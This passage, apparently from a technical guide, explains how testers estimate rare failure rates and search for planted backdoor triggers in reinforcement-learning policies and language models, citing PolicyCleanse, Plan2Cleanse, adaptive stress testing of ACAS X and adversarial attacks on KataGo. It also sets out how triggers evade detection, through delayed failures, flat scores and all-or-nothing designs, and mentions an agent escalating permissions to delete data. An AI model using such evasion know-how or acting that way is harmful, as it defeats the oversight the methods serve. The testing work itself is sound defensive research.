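Long episodes also cause difficulty, because the weight of an episode is the product of the weights at every step, so small deviations multiply. If the weight at each step has a mean of 1 and a variance of only 0.01, the effective sample size over 1,000 independent steps shrinks by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with proposals that depend on the current state, and combines several of them so that one can cover a kind of failure that another misses.

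### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Splitting avoids weights altogether. The tester leaves the probabilities unchanged and breaks the route to failure into stages that are each fairly common. The Hopper's episode ends when its torso tilts by 0.2 radians, so the tester could set intermediate levels at 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16. The failure probability is then

P(reach 0.10) × P(reach 0.13, given 0.10) × P(reach 0.16, given 0.13) × P(reach 0.2, given 0.16).

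If each of the four factors is 1 in 10, p is 1 in 10,000. The tester runs 1,000 episodes and saves the simulator state whenever the tilt first passes 0.10, which happens about 100 times. The next 1,000 runs start from those saved states with fresh randomness, and about 100 of them pass 0.13. After four stages and 4,000 runs, the estimate has a standard error of roughly 19 percent of p if the stages are nearly independent. Random testing would need about 280,000 episodes to reach the same precision. Subset simulation applies the same idea to starting conditions. It makes small random changes to the conditions that came closest to failure and keeps the changed versions that come at least as close.

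Splitting therefore needs a score that rises as a run approaches failure. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, call the choice of score the main factor in the method's efficiency. The number of levels also matters, because with too few, most runs end before reaching the target, and with too many, the extra bookkeeping slows the test.

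As an example where scoring is difficult, Dengler and colleagues use a system with mains electricity and a backup supply, which fails only if the two break down in a certain order. On the shortest route to failure, the backup breaks down twice, each time unusually early, while the mains lasts almost as long as it can. A score based only on which parts are currently broken would miss this, so it must also include the time left on each part's clock. They tested their scores on models of component failures and queues, not on learned policies.

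A trigger gives a useful score when it is an extreme version of something ordinary. If the Hopper policy handles mild shoves well, wobbles after stronger ones and falls after the hardest, its tilt rises gradually toward failure. A car that gets steadily closer to the vehicle in front may also approach failure gradually.

A planted pattern usually gives no such warning. The Hopper hops normally until three readings match, so an episode with two matching readings has no more tilt than one with none. The tilt rises only after the trigger appears, when the rare event has already happened. The 1,000 runs of the first stage would include a 1-in-10,000 trigger only about 10 percent of the time. If they missed it, splitting would estimate how often the robot falls for ordinary reasons. The distance from the readings to the trigger values would be an excellent score, but a tester who knew those values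 could present the trigger directly.

Trigger sequences are similarly difficult. After two of three light pushes, the robot may look exactly as it did before the first. If the policy has a memory, its internal state must record the pushes, so a tester with access to the network might be able to derive a score from that state. Partial matches too weak to cause a failure might also shift the policy's actions slightly. Gong and colleagues' triggers still worked with small errors in the readings, but it is unclear whether the effect fades gradually enough as the errors grow to guide a search.

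Uesato and colleagues ruled out subset simulation because they treated each episode's outcome as pass or fail. For the humanoid, an obvious alternative would have been to score each episode by the lowest head height. Lipkis and Agogino use this kind of score in a related method. They start with a failure already found by a search, vary the disturbances at random to generate similar failures, and estimate the logarithm of the failure probability from how close the runs come to failing. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the score would be the smallest distance between two aircraft.

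### Defensive mixtures and guaranteed bounds

A tester who is unsure of the proposal can include ordinary episodes in it. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a defensive mixture,

Q(x) = α × S(x) + (1 − α) × P(x),

where S concentrates on the suspected failures and α is the share of episodes that come from it. Since Q is never below (1 − α) × P, no weight can exceed 1 ÷ (1 − α). The support condition always holds.

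The earlier Hopper test with hard shoves in half of its episodes was almost such a mixture, with α at 0.5. In 1,000 episodes it would include about five of the unexpected light shoves, and the chance of missing them all would be under 1 percent. For a trigger that S ignores completely, the mixture needs twice as many episodes as random testing. If the trigger appears in 1 episode in 10,000 and always causes a failure, the mixture needs 60,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, while random testing needs 30,000.

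The cap on the weights also allows Dietrich and colleagues to prove an upper bound that holds for any number of episodes. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

estimate + √(2V × ln(2/β) ÷ n) + 7 × ln(2/β) ÷ (3(n − 1)(1 − α)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. They tested it on a car that has to brake behind another. A simplified model had produced a set of supposedly safe starting conditions by assuming braking at 8 meters per second squared, but the actual car managed only 3. About 0.845 percent of the starting conditions led to a collision, nearly all of them at the edge of the set. As n grew, the weighted bound approached the true rate at a speed close to 1/n, while the standard binomial bound improved at about 1/√n.

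The gain was much smaller for a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs with α at 0.15, the weighted bound was 1.38 percent and the binomial bound was 1.43 percent, with a true rate of about 1.37 percent. The region Dietrich and colleagues had learned for S missed some of the failures, but the bound remained valid because the other 85 percent of the mixture came from ordinary conditions.

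This bound is less useful for a policy that passes every episode. With no failures, the estimate and V are zero, but the last term remains. At 95 percent confidence, that term is at least 8.6/n, and with α at 0.5 it is 17/n, compared with 3/n from the rule of three. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the tester could exclude failure rates above 0.17 percent with the weighted test and above 0.03 percent with a random one. The weighted bound is looser because the formula allows for unseen failures with the largest possible weight. A tester can use the method to measure a noticeable failure rate, but not to certify a very low one with fewer episodes than random testing needs.

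### A robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian et al., 2026) used importance sampling to evaluate a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, crossing bumpy ground. At each step, the simulator chooses one of 10,000 combinations of a bump's position, width and height. A risk model trained on the robot's earlier failures scores every combination. If the highest score passes a threshold, the simulator favors dangerous bumps; otherwise it chooses among all bumps with equal probability. It also stops favoring dangerous bumps when the episode's accumulated importance weight passes a limit.

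The original policy failed in an estimated 0.0358 percent of episodes, based on 119,990 weighted runs. Random testing would have produced about 43 failures in that many runs. The weighted test produced at least 681, the number of episodes He and colleagues list in which the original policy failed and their improved policy succeeded. The improved policy's estimated failure rate was 0.0147 percent.

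Whenever the simulator samples dangerous bumps more often, it draws only 1 percent of bumps from the full range. A bump that the risk model rates as perfectly safe then comes up a hundredth as often as normal and has a weight of 100 for that step. The risk model was also used to select the training data for the improved policy, so if it misses a kind of failure, training is unlikely to fix that failure and the evaluation is unlikely to reveal it. A tester should therefore use a separate risk model, or at least add some random episodes.

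He and colleagues also evaluated a physical robot arm that places a banana on a plate, and they tested riskier object positions more often. The original policy's weighted failure rate over 50 trials was 11.15 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 6.2 to 16.7 percent. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 12.44. They computed the interval by resampling the 50 recorded trials, so it cannot reflect kinds of failure that never occurred in those trials.

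### Rare outputs of language models

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so an agent built on one can behave safely a million times and then do something disastrous with the same prompt. Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of such outputs by changing the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behavior. The altered model, which produces these rare outputs often, serves as the proposal. Each output's importance weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

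They train the altered model with two opposing terms. One rewards it for moving toward the event, and the other penalizes it for departing from the original model's probabilities. The program adjusts the penalty according to the effective sample size. The training signal does not have to define the failure exactly. In one of their examples, the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then issuing a destructive delete command. Rewarding only the delete command is good enough, because every such failure includes it. This wastes some samples on harmless attempts, whereas a signal that does not cover some of the failures would leave them out of the estimate.

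Yang and colleagues tested the method on simpler events whose true probabilities they could calculate independently. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, and 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most of the events consisted of a particular token appearing in a short text. On GPT-2, for ten events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,103 texts of 50 tokens to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95 percent of attempts, while random sampling needed 92.4 million. Training each altered model took another 38,400 texts. Counting all computation, the method was about 950 times as efficient as random sampling.

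The advantage was smaller for more complex events. When three given tokens had to appear in any order, the largest reduction was 196-fold in texts and 11-fold in total computation. For the most common of these events, training the altered model took far more computation than it saved. An earlier method by Dorman and colleagues, which follows a score toward the event, recorded no events in the same tests when the probability was below about 1 in 100,000.

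All of these estimates apply to one fixed prompt, because the method samples only the model's choices of words. If a planted trigger is a phrase that the tester's prompt does not contain, the method can correctly report a failure probability of one in a billion for a model that fails whenever the phrase appears. Finding the phrase requires varying the input. Yang and colleagues cite work by Wu and Hilton that samples random inputs to estimate how often a model's most likely next token is a given target. That approach also requires the tester to specify the target output in advance, and the distribution of inputs must include the trigger.

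## Searching for the states that make a policy fail

Finding one failure can take much less testing than estimating how often failures occur, as it did for the simulated humanoid. A search can also try conditions that the test distribution never produces, but it does not measure the frequency of failures. If a search finds a set of three pushes that topples the Hopper, the tester still does not know how often those pushes will occur.

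### What to vary, how to score it and what access it takes

A search can vary the starting state, the disturbances during an episode, the observations or an opponent's moves. The choice of what to vary limits which triggers the search can find.

The search also needs a score that ranks episodes by how close they came to failure. A pass-or-fail score gives every passing episode the same value, so it can't guide the search until the first failure is found. The policy's return, the smallest distance to an obstacle, or a prediction like the one Uesato and colleagues used can rank the passing episodes too.

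A buyer with a simulator can run many searches using only an interface that returns the policy's actions. Tree searches need a simulator that can return to an earlier point in an episode, either by restoring a saved state or by replaying the same random numbers. Methods that follow gradients through the network need its weights, which a vendor may not release.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing treats the environment as a learning agent and rewards it when the system under test fails. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The agent controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an alert. Its reward had three parts:

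- At each step, it received log P(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance x in the current state s.
- If the episode ended in a failure, it received a fixed bonus.
- If the episode ended safely, it lost points equal to the miss distance, which was the distance between the aircraft at their closest.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the agent scores highest on the most likely path to failure. The bonus must be large enough for an unlikely failure to outscore a likely safe flight.

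ACAS X came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search controlled only the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same flight, the search could return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led to it, and it output a list of seeds that recreated the failure. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the seeds, but *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) notes that other reinforcement learning algorithms also work.

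The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each. In 18 encounters, it found a near-collision, where the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In one of them, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and instructions to climb at the same rate, so they never separated. The ACAS X developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

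### Why likely paths lead away from planted triggers

Lee and colleagues had a good reason to favor likely paths. Almost any system fails in some situation, such as when an oncoming car swerves into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, so a list of such situations doesn't help a developer much. Among accidental failures, the most likely one is usually the most urgent to fix because it will probably happen first.

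An attacker can present a planted trigger at will, so its natural probability is a poor guide to its danger. Suppose the Hopper falls after a hard shove, which has a probability of 1 in 500, and also after a planted sequence of pushes, which has a probability of 1 in a billion. The search gives both falls the same bonus and adds the natural log of each probability, −6.2 for the shove and −20.7 for the planted sequence, so the shove scores 14.5 points higher. Once the search has found the shove, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely failure.

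The seed-based version rarely tests improbable disturbances. It picks new seeds with equal probability, so the simulator draws disturbances from their ordinary distribution. A search of 2,000 flights with 50 steps each includes at most 100,000 draws, so a disturbance with a one-in-a-million chance at each step has at most a 10 percent chance of appearing. The search also can't test disturbances that the simulator never generates.

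A tester who suspects a planted trigger can remove the likelihood term and let the search choose disturbances directly. The search will then find more failures that no policy could have avoided, so the tester will need to compare the policy with others.

### Training an opponent to find the trigger

To find triggers that are sequences of an opponent's moves, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, trained a second policy to play the opponent. The suspect policy stays fixed while the opponent learns. At each step, the opponent's reward is the suspect policy's reward with the sign reversed. The experiments used contests between two simulated robots, such as a race to opposite finish lines, with triggers planted by the BACKDOORL attack.

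In each training episode, the opponent first acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 steps against a four-legged robot called Ant. It then stays still for 50 steps while the program monitors the suspect policy, because a triggered policy takes time to fail. The opponent gains 1,000 points if the humanoid falls, or if Ant's total reward is far below what it usually gets against an idle opponent. Otherwise, the opponent loses 1,000 points.

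The starting positions affect whether a trigger works, so Guo and colleagues trained a separate opponent for each of many random seeds. They tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies for each robot and game. The opponents found a trigger on at least 11.6 percent of seeds for Ant and 36.6 percent for humanoids. By combining results across seeds, they identified every backdoored policy and flagged no clean ones. If a search succeeds on 11.6 percent of seeds and the seeds are independent, a tester needs 25 seeds for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

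PolicyCleanse relies on the triggered policy failing quickly. An attack designed to test this weakness repeatedly adjusted how badly the triggered policy played until PolicyCleanse no longer detected it, which took 10 to 13 rounds. The resulting policies took 14 to 59 percent longer to fail, and in three of the four games they failed little more often than clean policies. An attacker who wanted only a small, delayed loss might accept these limits.

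### Planning the opponent's moves with a tree search

Plan2Cleanse, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, searches for the moves directly instead of training an opponent. It builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is a possible opponent move. The search repeats these steps:

1. Start from a chosen state and follow existing branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Choose a new opponent move. With a fixed probability, draw it at random from all possible moves. Otherwise, draw it from the region around the best move so far, which contains every move closer to that one than to any other move already tried.
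3. Run the simulator for one step, let the suspect policy respond, and record its reward with the sign reversed.
4. Continue the episode to a fixed depth to estimate how much more reward the policy will lose.
5. Update the scores of the moves that led there.

When the budget runs out, the tester replays the highest-scoring sequences and keeps those that reliably cause a failure. The score of a move is

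reward lost now + γ × best score among the next moves,

where γ is the discount factor. Using the best score instead of the average makes sense because the searcher chooses every opponent move, so one damaging continuation is enough. But this also preserves lucky results. If the policy stumbles by chance, the sequence keeps its high score, which is why the replays are necessary.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Humanoid, Ant and a simulated wireless network. In the network, the policy assigns phones to base stations and sets their transmission power. The trigger is a sequence of signal measurements from a malicious phone, and the attack succeeds if another phone with a stable signal loses its connection. The researchers grouped the network policies by how readily each one responded to its trigger.

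They trained 10 backdoored policies for each environment and ran each search method on 500 random seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table shows the average share of seeds on which each method found at least one valid trigger.

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Network, high response | Network, moderate | Network, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.735 |
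| PolicyCleanse | 0.595 | 0.609 | 0.949 | 0.484 | 0.121 |
| Random moves | 0.586 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Ordinary untriggered play | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The tree search helps most clearly on the least responsive network policies, which have a low conditional failure rate h. On these policies, even the correct sequence usually causes no failure on a single try. Keeping the best score probably helps because one failure is enough to mark a branch as promising.

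These figures are shares of seeds, not policies, so a rate of 0.735 does not mean that 26.5 percent of the policies would escape detection after many searches. A few policies could also be much harder than the rest. The rates also depend on the episode budget. PolicyCleanse reached about 80 percent on Humanoid in its original experiments, which allowed 3,000 episodes instead of 1,000.

Random moves did almost as well as PolicyCleanse on Ant. Chen and colleagues suggest that Ant's more constrained movement gives random moves a reasonable chance of setting off the trigger. Ant has 8 control values, compared with Humanoid's 17, so there are fewer combinations to try. The rule for accepting a trigger also differs, because Humanoid must fall, while an unusually large drop in return is enough on Ant. If returns followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce such a drop in about 3 percent of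 1,000-episode searches, far too few to account for a rate of 0.586.

The random-move results also indicate how rare these triggers were. If every episode had the same independent chance of success, a success rate of 0.586 after 1,000 episodes on Ant would mean that random moves set off the trigger in about 1 in 1,100 episodes. The same calculation gives 1 in 33,000 on Humanoid and 1 in 66,000 for the least responsive network policies. A trigger that random moves would set off once in a billion episodes could also be much harder for the tree search to find.

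A separate version of Plan2Cleanse handles image patches in Atari video games. It divides each frame into 49 cells, paints over one cell at a time and checks whether the policy's action changes. If painting over exactly one cell changes the action, that cell receives a vote. For four patch designs, 70 to 94 percent of the votes went to the correct cell. But Chen and colleagues had already put the patch into 10 percent of the frames, and the method can only locate a patch that appears in the tester's recorded frames.

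### Sampling near the boundary between success and failure

Many accidental weaknesses cause failures gradually more often as conditions get harder. A gripper may always hold a light, rough object, occasionally drop a heavier one and almost always drop a heavy, slippery one. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) concentrates tests where the outcome is least certain. It varies eight conditions, including the object's friction, mass and size, the number of obstacles and the error in the robot's joint positions.

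The first stage spread 20,000 simulated runs evenly over these conditions, half of them on a Franka Panda robot arm. Kim then divided the range of each continuous condition into 10 bins and kept the bins in which the Franka arm succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. The second stage ran 10,000 more tests where the selected ranges overlapped. The success rate was 33.3 percent in the first stage and 63.9 percent in the second. The two stages took less than 14 hours in total on one workstation.

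The extra tests slightly improved a model that predicts failure from the conditions. Given one failed and one successful run, it rated the failed run as riskier 78.0 percent of the time, up from 75.4 percent. Kim developed the method on a scripted controller, so the results do not show how well the method maps the failures of a learned policy.

Boundary sampling could easily miss a planted trigger. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95 percent of runs, except in a small region that covers 1 in 10,000 combinations of conditions, where it always fails. A first stage of 10,000 runs would sample that region about once and produce about 500 ordinary failures elsewhere. Every bin would still have a success rate near 95 percent, so the second stage would have no boundary to sample.

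### Beating a superhuman Go program

A targeted search can find a severe weakness that nobody planted. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found one in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go-playing program, by training an opponent against a fixed copy of it. When planning ahead, the opponent used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required querying the network on arbitrary positions but not reading its weights. They started with weak early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the opponent improved, because an opponent that always loses learns little.

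The first successful opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without look-ahead, though it was trained with only 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule, a new search found the cyclic attack, in which the opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

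The cyclic attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 look-ahead steps per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, because it learned to exploit one weakness without learning to play Go well.

Training the cyclic attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo's own evaluation would have been a poor guide for the search. In most of the games it lost, KataGo predicted a win with more than 99 percent confidence, and its confidence often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

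In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but after more training against the updated program, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 steps per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- **Training on attack positions.** A new attacker won 91 percent of games against the strongest network from December 2023 by inducing it to give away two stones. That result was at 512 steps per move, and the attack worked less well with more look-ahead. Another cyclic attacker won 56 percent of games against a May 2024 network at 65,536 steps.
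- **Nine rounds of attack and defense.** The final program beat all earlier attackers, but a newly trained one won 81 percent of games at 512 steps per move. Its training used less than 5 percent as much computing as the defense.
- **A different type of network.** The cyclic attack also beat a program built on a vision transformer. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that all the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, so this experiment tested whether that design was to blame.

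A tester therefore can't show that a new version of a policy is safe by replaying old attacks. Attack settings may not carry over either. In an experiment in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) with six defended policies and 432 versions of one attack, settings that worked against one policy often failed against others. Training a new attacker each time can take a long time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a faster method that searches for difficult game situations without training an attacker.

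### How searches go wrong

A guided search loses most of its benefit when the score stays flat until the policy fails. Suppose a trigger consists of ten moves, and a random move is close enough to the correct one 10 percent of the time. If the return drops slightly after each correct move, the search can find the moves one by one in about 100 attempts. If the return drops only after the tenth, the search must get all ten right at once, which takes about 10 billion attempts on average.

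A tester can sometimes supply a better score. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) includes an optional score that distinguishes between runs that do not fail. But for a planted trigger, a useful score is as hard to find here as it was for splitting.

Chen and colleagues found that their tree search still succeeded on nearly every seed when the policy received a reward only at the end, for winning or losing. But their backdoored policies also responded to sequences that resembled the planted trigger without matching it. A policy that required a closer match would be harder to expose.

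A search can also miss a long trigger if it stops too early. PolicyCleanse acted for only 10 steps against humanoids whose planted triggers lasted 25, and it still succeeded because shorter, different sequences also set off the failure. If a policy responded only to the complete 25 steps, a 10-step search could not find the trigger.

Simulator errors can produce false failures. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found involved a pilot suddenly diving or climbing toward another aircraft. Their simulator left out the early traffic warnings that make real pilots less likely to do this, so it overstated how often such failures occur. A search without a likelihood term is even more prone to false failures, because it can exploit any unrealistic simulator behavior that makes the policy fail.

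Kim reports that a robot model called GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65 percent of tests in one simulator and in none of 68 scenarios in another. Kim attributes the gap to the simulators, but the 68 scenarios were industrial, so the tasks may have contributed. All seven learned models in the comparison scored zero on those scenarios. When every model fails, a tester should check the cameras, controls and connection to the simulator before concluding that any one policy has a trigger.

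The search may also find an ordinary weakness and miss a planted trigger. In a sumo game, Guo and colleagues' backdoored humanoids sometimes fell when they faced an untrained probing opponent, probably because they had adapted too closely to the opponents they met in training. Such a fall is a real failure, but it doesn't show that the search has found the trigger.

### Confirming a suspected trigger

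A search that reports the worst of 1,000 episodes will find a bad episode for many policies, even those without a trigger. For example, a policy that falls in 3 percent of ordinary episodes will fall in about 30 of the 1,000. The tester should first replay the episode with the same random numbers to confirm that the failure is reproducible and to see what happened, then repeat the suspected condition with new random numbers.

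If 16 of 20 new replays fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that h is at least about 60 percent for episodes like these. The original episode must not count toward the 20, because the search selected it for its bad outcome. A few replays without a failure do not rule out a trigger that works only some of the time.

The tester should also run the same episodes with ordinary moves in place of the suspected trigger. If the policy fails just as often, the suspected moves are not the cause. If it fails much less often, the tester can remove or change the moves one at a time to find which ones matter.

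Testers should then run clean policies trained for the same task under the same condition, to check whether it is simply too difficult. Chen and colleagues ran their full search on clean policies and found no valid triggers in any environment, which suggests that their acceptance rules rarely count ordinary mishaps as triggers.

Lee and colleagues built this comparison into the search. Their differential version runs two systems in parallel, adding points when the tested system fails and subtracting them when the baseline fails. For each of 2,700 aircraft encounters, they kept the 10 highest-scoring flights, 27,000 in total. In 28 of these, ACAS X had a near-collision while TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, did not. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 flights in which TCAS had a near-collision and ACAS X did not. ACAS X was safer overall, so a system can have failures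 that a baseline avoids without being worse or compromised.

A difference from clean policies doesn't prove tampering either. The opponent trained against KataGo won only 6.1 percent of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against a third, ELF OpenGo. A tester who used those programs as clean references might have suspected that somebody planted the weakness in KataGo. But a human expert learned the cyclic strategy from the opponent's games and beat Leela Zero with it too. If the training data is available, the tester can look for stronger evidence of tampering, such as many records that pair the suspected pattern with bad actions and high rewards, as in Gong and colleagues' altered datasets.

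## What it means when a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failure, the policy may have no trigger, or the search may have missed it. The result is reassuring only if the search would probably have found a trigger had one existed. A tester can estimate that probability from how much of the state space the search covered, or measure it by running the search on policies with known triggers.

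### How much of the space a search covers

If each step offers m distinguishable inputs and the trigger is one particular sequence of k inputs, there are mᵏ candidate sequences. With 10 inputs and 8 steps, there are 100 million candidates, so 1,000 distinct trials cover 1 in 100,000 of them. A 50% chance of finding the trigger takes 50 million distinct trials, or about 1,400 processor-days at the speed of the humanoid simulations described earlier. If the trigger is four steps longer, the same chance takes 10,000 times as much computing.

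A long episode can test many sequences if the trigger works at any moment. An episode of 1,000 steps contains 993 overlapping sequences of eight steps, so 1,000 episodes of random moves would cover almost 1 percent of the candidate sequences.

But 10 inputs per step is low for a robot. Guo and colleagues point out that the tester doesn't know the trigger's length and that each move can take continuous values. Even if an opponent could set each of the simulated humanoid's 17 controls only to high or low, it would have 131,072 possible moves per step and about 10⁵¹ possible sequences of ten moves.

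No search could find one particular sequence by chance among all the possible ones. But when Chen and colleagues tried random moves on backdoored humanoids, they set off a trigger on 3 percent of seeds, so those policies must respond to an enormous number of sequences. Their tree search found sequences that were close to the planted trigger and clearly different from those in clean runs. The chance that a search finds a trigger therefore depends on the share of all sequences that set off the failure, which a tester who doesn't know the trigger doesn't know.

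### Partial and all-or-nothing responses

The earlier example of a ten-move trigger showed how much a search gains if the return drops after every correct move. If the return drops only after a block of several correct moves, the search has to solve one whole block at a time. For the trigger with 10 inputs and 8 steps, the largest number of trials it could need is:

| The return drops after every | Trials needed at most |
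|---|---|
| 1 correct move | 80 |
| 2 correct moves | 400 |
| 4 correct moves | 20,000 |
| 8 correct moves | 100 million |

The drop must also be large enough to detect. If it is 10 points and returns have a standard deviation of 100, the tester needs about 600 episodes per candidate to detect it reliably. That raises the best case from 80 episodes to about 50,000, still far fewer than 100 million.

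The last row describes an all-or-nothing trigger, for which a sophisticated search does no better than trying random sequences without repeats.

Networks that learn a trigger from altered data usually seem able to respond to it partially. Gong and colleagues' Hopper policies, for example, already lost much of their performance after 5 triggered steps. But an attacker who can edit the finished policy could add an exact rule, like the one in artificial policy B.

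### Measuring a search with planted triggers

The detection rate, d, is the share of policies with a known trigger in which a given search finds that trigger. To measure d, a tester can make copies of the policy, plant a different trigger in each, and check that every copy still passes the acceptance test but fails when its trigger appears. A colleague who doesn't know the triggers then runs the search on each copy, with the same budget and rules for confirming a failure as in the real search. The colleague should also receive some unaltered copies, to show how often the search raises a false alarm.

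Planting a trigger by retraining requires the network's weights. A buyer with only an interface can instead use a small program that sits between the policy and the simulator and replaces the policy's action whenever a chosen condition holds. Such a trigger is all-or-nothing, whereas one planted by retraining tends to respond to near matches too, so it is worth testing both kinds if possible.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a large program of this kind run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. Evaluation teams planted triggers in image classifiers, language models and reinforcement learning policies, then scored other teams' detectors on held-out models. Techniques that worked for one type of AI often failed for another, and adapting them took a lot of work. A vendor's figure for d on image classifiers is therefore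 weak evidence of what d would be for a robot policy.

A small number of planted triggers gives only a rough estimate of d. If the search finds all n of them, the zero-failure bound applies with misses in place of failed episodes, and the tester can be 95 percent confident that d is above 0.05^(1/n). This lower bound is only 74 percent if the search finds all of 10 triggers, and 94 percent if it finds all of 50. The tester should set aside some planted triggers while tuning the search, because a search tuned to find one set of triggers may miss others.

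Chen and colleagues suggest repeating a search with several random seeds to reduce the risk of missing a rare trigger. Repeated searches of the same policy shouldn't be treated as independent, because the success rate may vary between policies. PolicyCleanse succeeded on an average of 12.1 percent of seeds for the least responsive network policies. If every policy had that rate, ten searches would find 72 percent of the triggers. If half the policies had a rate of 24.2 percent and the other half had a rate of zero, the average would be the same, but ten searches would find only 47 percent of the triggers, and no number of searches would find more than half. A tester who plans to run ten searches should measure d for all ten together.

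### Updating the probability of a trigger

Let π be the probability, before the search, that the policy has a trigger. If it has one, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − d. If it has none, the search always finds nothing, assuming that the confirmation checks remove all false alarms. The total probability of finding nothing is

π × (1 − d) + (1 − π) = 1 − πd.

The first term is the part that comes from policies with a trigger. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the policy has a trigger after an unsuccessful search is

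π(1 − d) ÷ (1 − πd).

Suppose the probability of a trigger before the search, π, is 5 percent. Chen and colleagues' tree search found a trigger on 73.5 percent of seeds for the least responsive network policies. With d = 0.735, if the search finds nothing, the probability of a trigger falls to 0.01325 ÷ 0.96325, or about 1.4 percent. With PolicyCleanse's 12.1 percent success rate, it falls only to 4.4 percent. The table also includes other values of π and results for random moves, which succeeded on 1.5 percent of seeds.

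| Probability before the search | After, d = 0.735 | After, d = 0.121 | After, d = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 6.2% | 18.0% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 20.9% | 46.8% | 49.6% |

For the eight-step, all-or-nothing trigger above, 1,000 distinct trials give a d of 0.00001, so a search that finds nothing leaves a starting probability of 5 percent almost unchanged.

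These results hold only for triggers like the planted ones. PolicyCleanse, for example, identified every backdoored policy in its developers' tests but missed backdoored policies that an attacker had adjusted to evade it. The detection rate also depends on the conditions during the search. In Chen and colleagues' wireless network, triggers were harder to detect when phones were close to a base station, because the strong normal signal masked the damage.

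The starting probability, π, is a judgment. The tester can base it on who trained the policy and who had access to the data, but can't get it from experiments on the policy. When people disagree about π, it helps to report the effect of the search separately. An unsuccessful search multiplies the odds of a trigger (the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't) by 1 − d. A tester can report that the search cut the odds to about a quarter of their previous value, and readers can apply that to their own starting odds.

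The definition of the trigger also affects π. Five percent may be reasonable for a deliberate backdoor, but a tester who asks whether any condition makes the policy fail should probably start near 100 percent. Starting from 95 percent, a search with d = 0.735 that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 83 percent.

### The beacons of Flight 447

Searchers for lost ships and aircraft use the same rule. Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009, and four stages of searching failed to find the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, represented its possible positions by 75,000 points. For each stage, they multiplied each point's probability by the chance that the searchers would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. The resulting map guided a new search in 2011, which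 found the wreck within a week.

They also had to rely on judgment. Their starting map combined three theories about the crash, which they weighted at 35, 35 and 30 percent after talking to the French investigators. They note that estimates of a sensor's detection rate are often subjective too, because nobody has tested the sensor on the object being sought. A policy tester has an advantage, because planting triggers to test a detection method takes little effort.

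In 2009, ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders of Air France Flight 447. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observed that the ships seem to have covered the crash site but heard nothing because the beacons had failed. According to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), the correct calculation allows for both the possibility that the beacons were working and the ships missed them and the possibility that the beacons weren't working.

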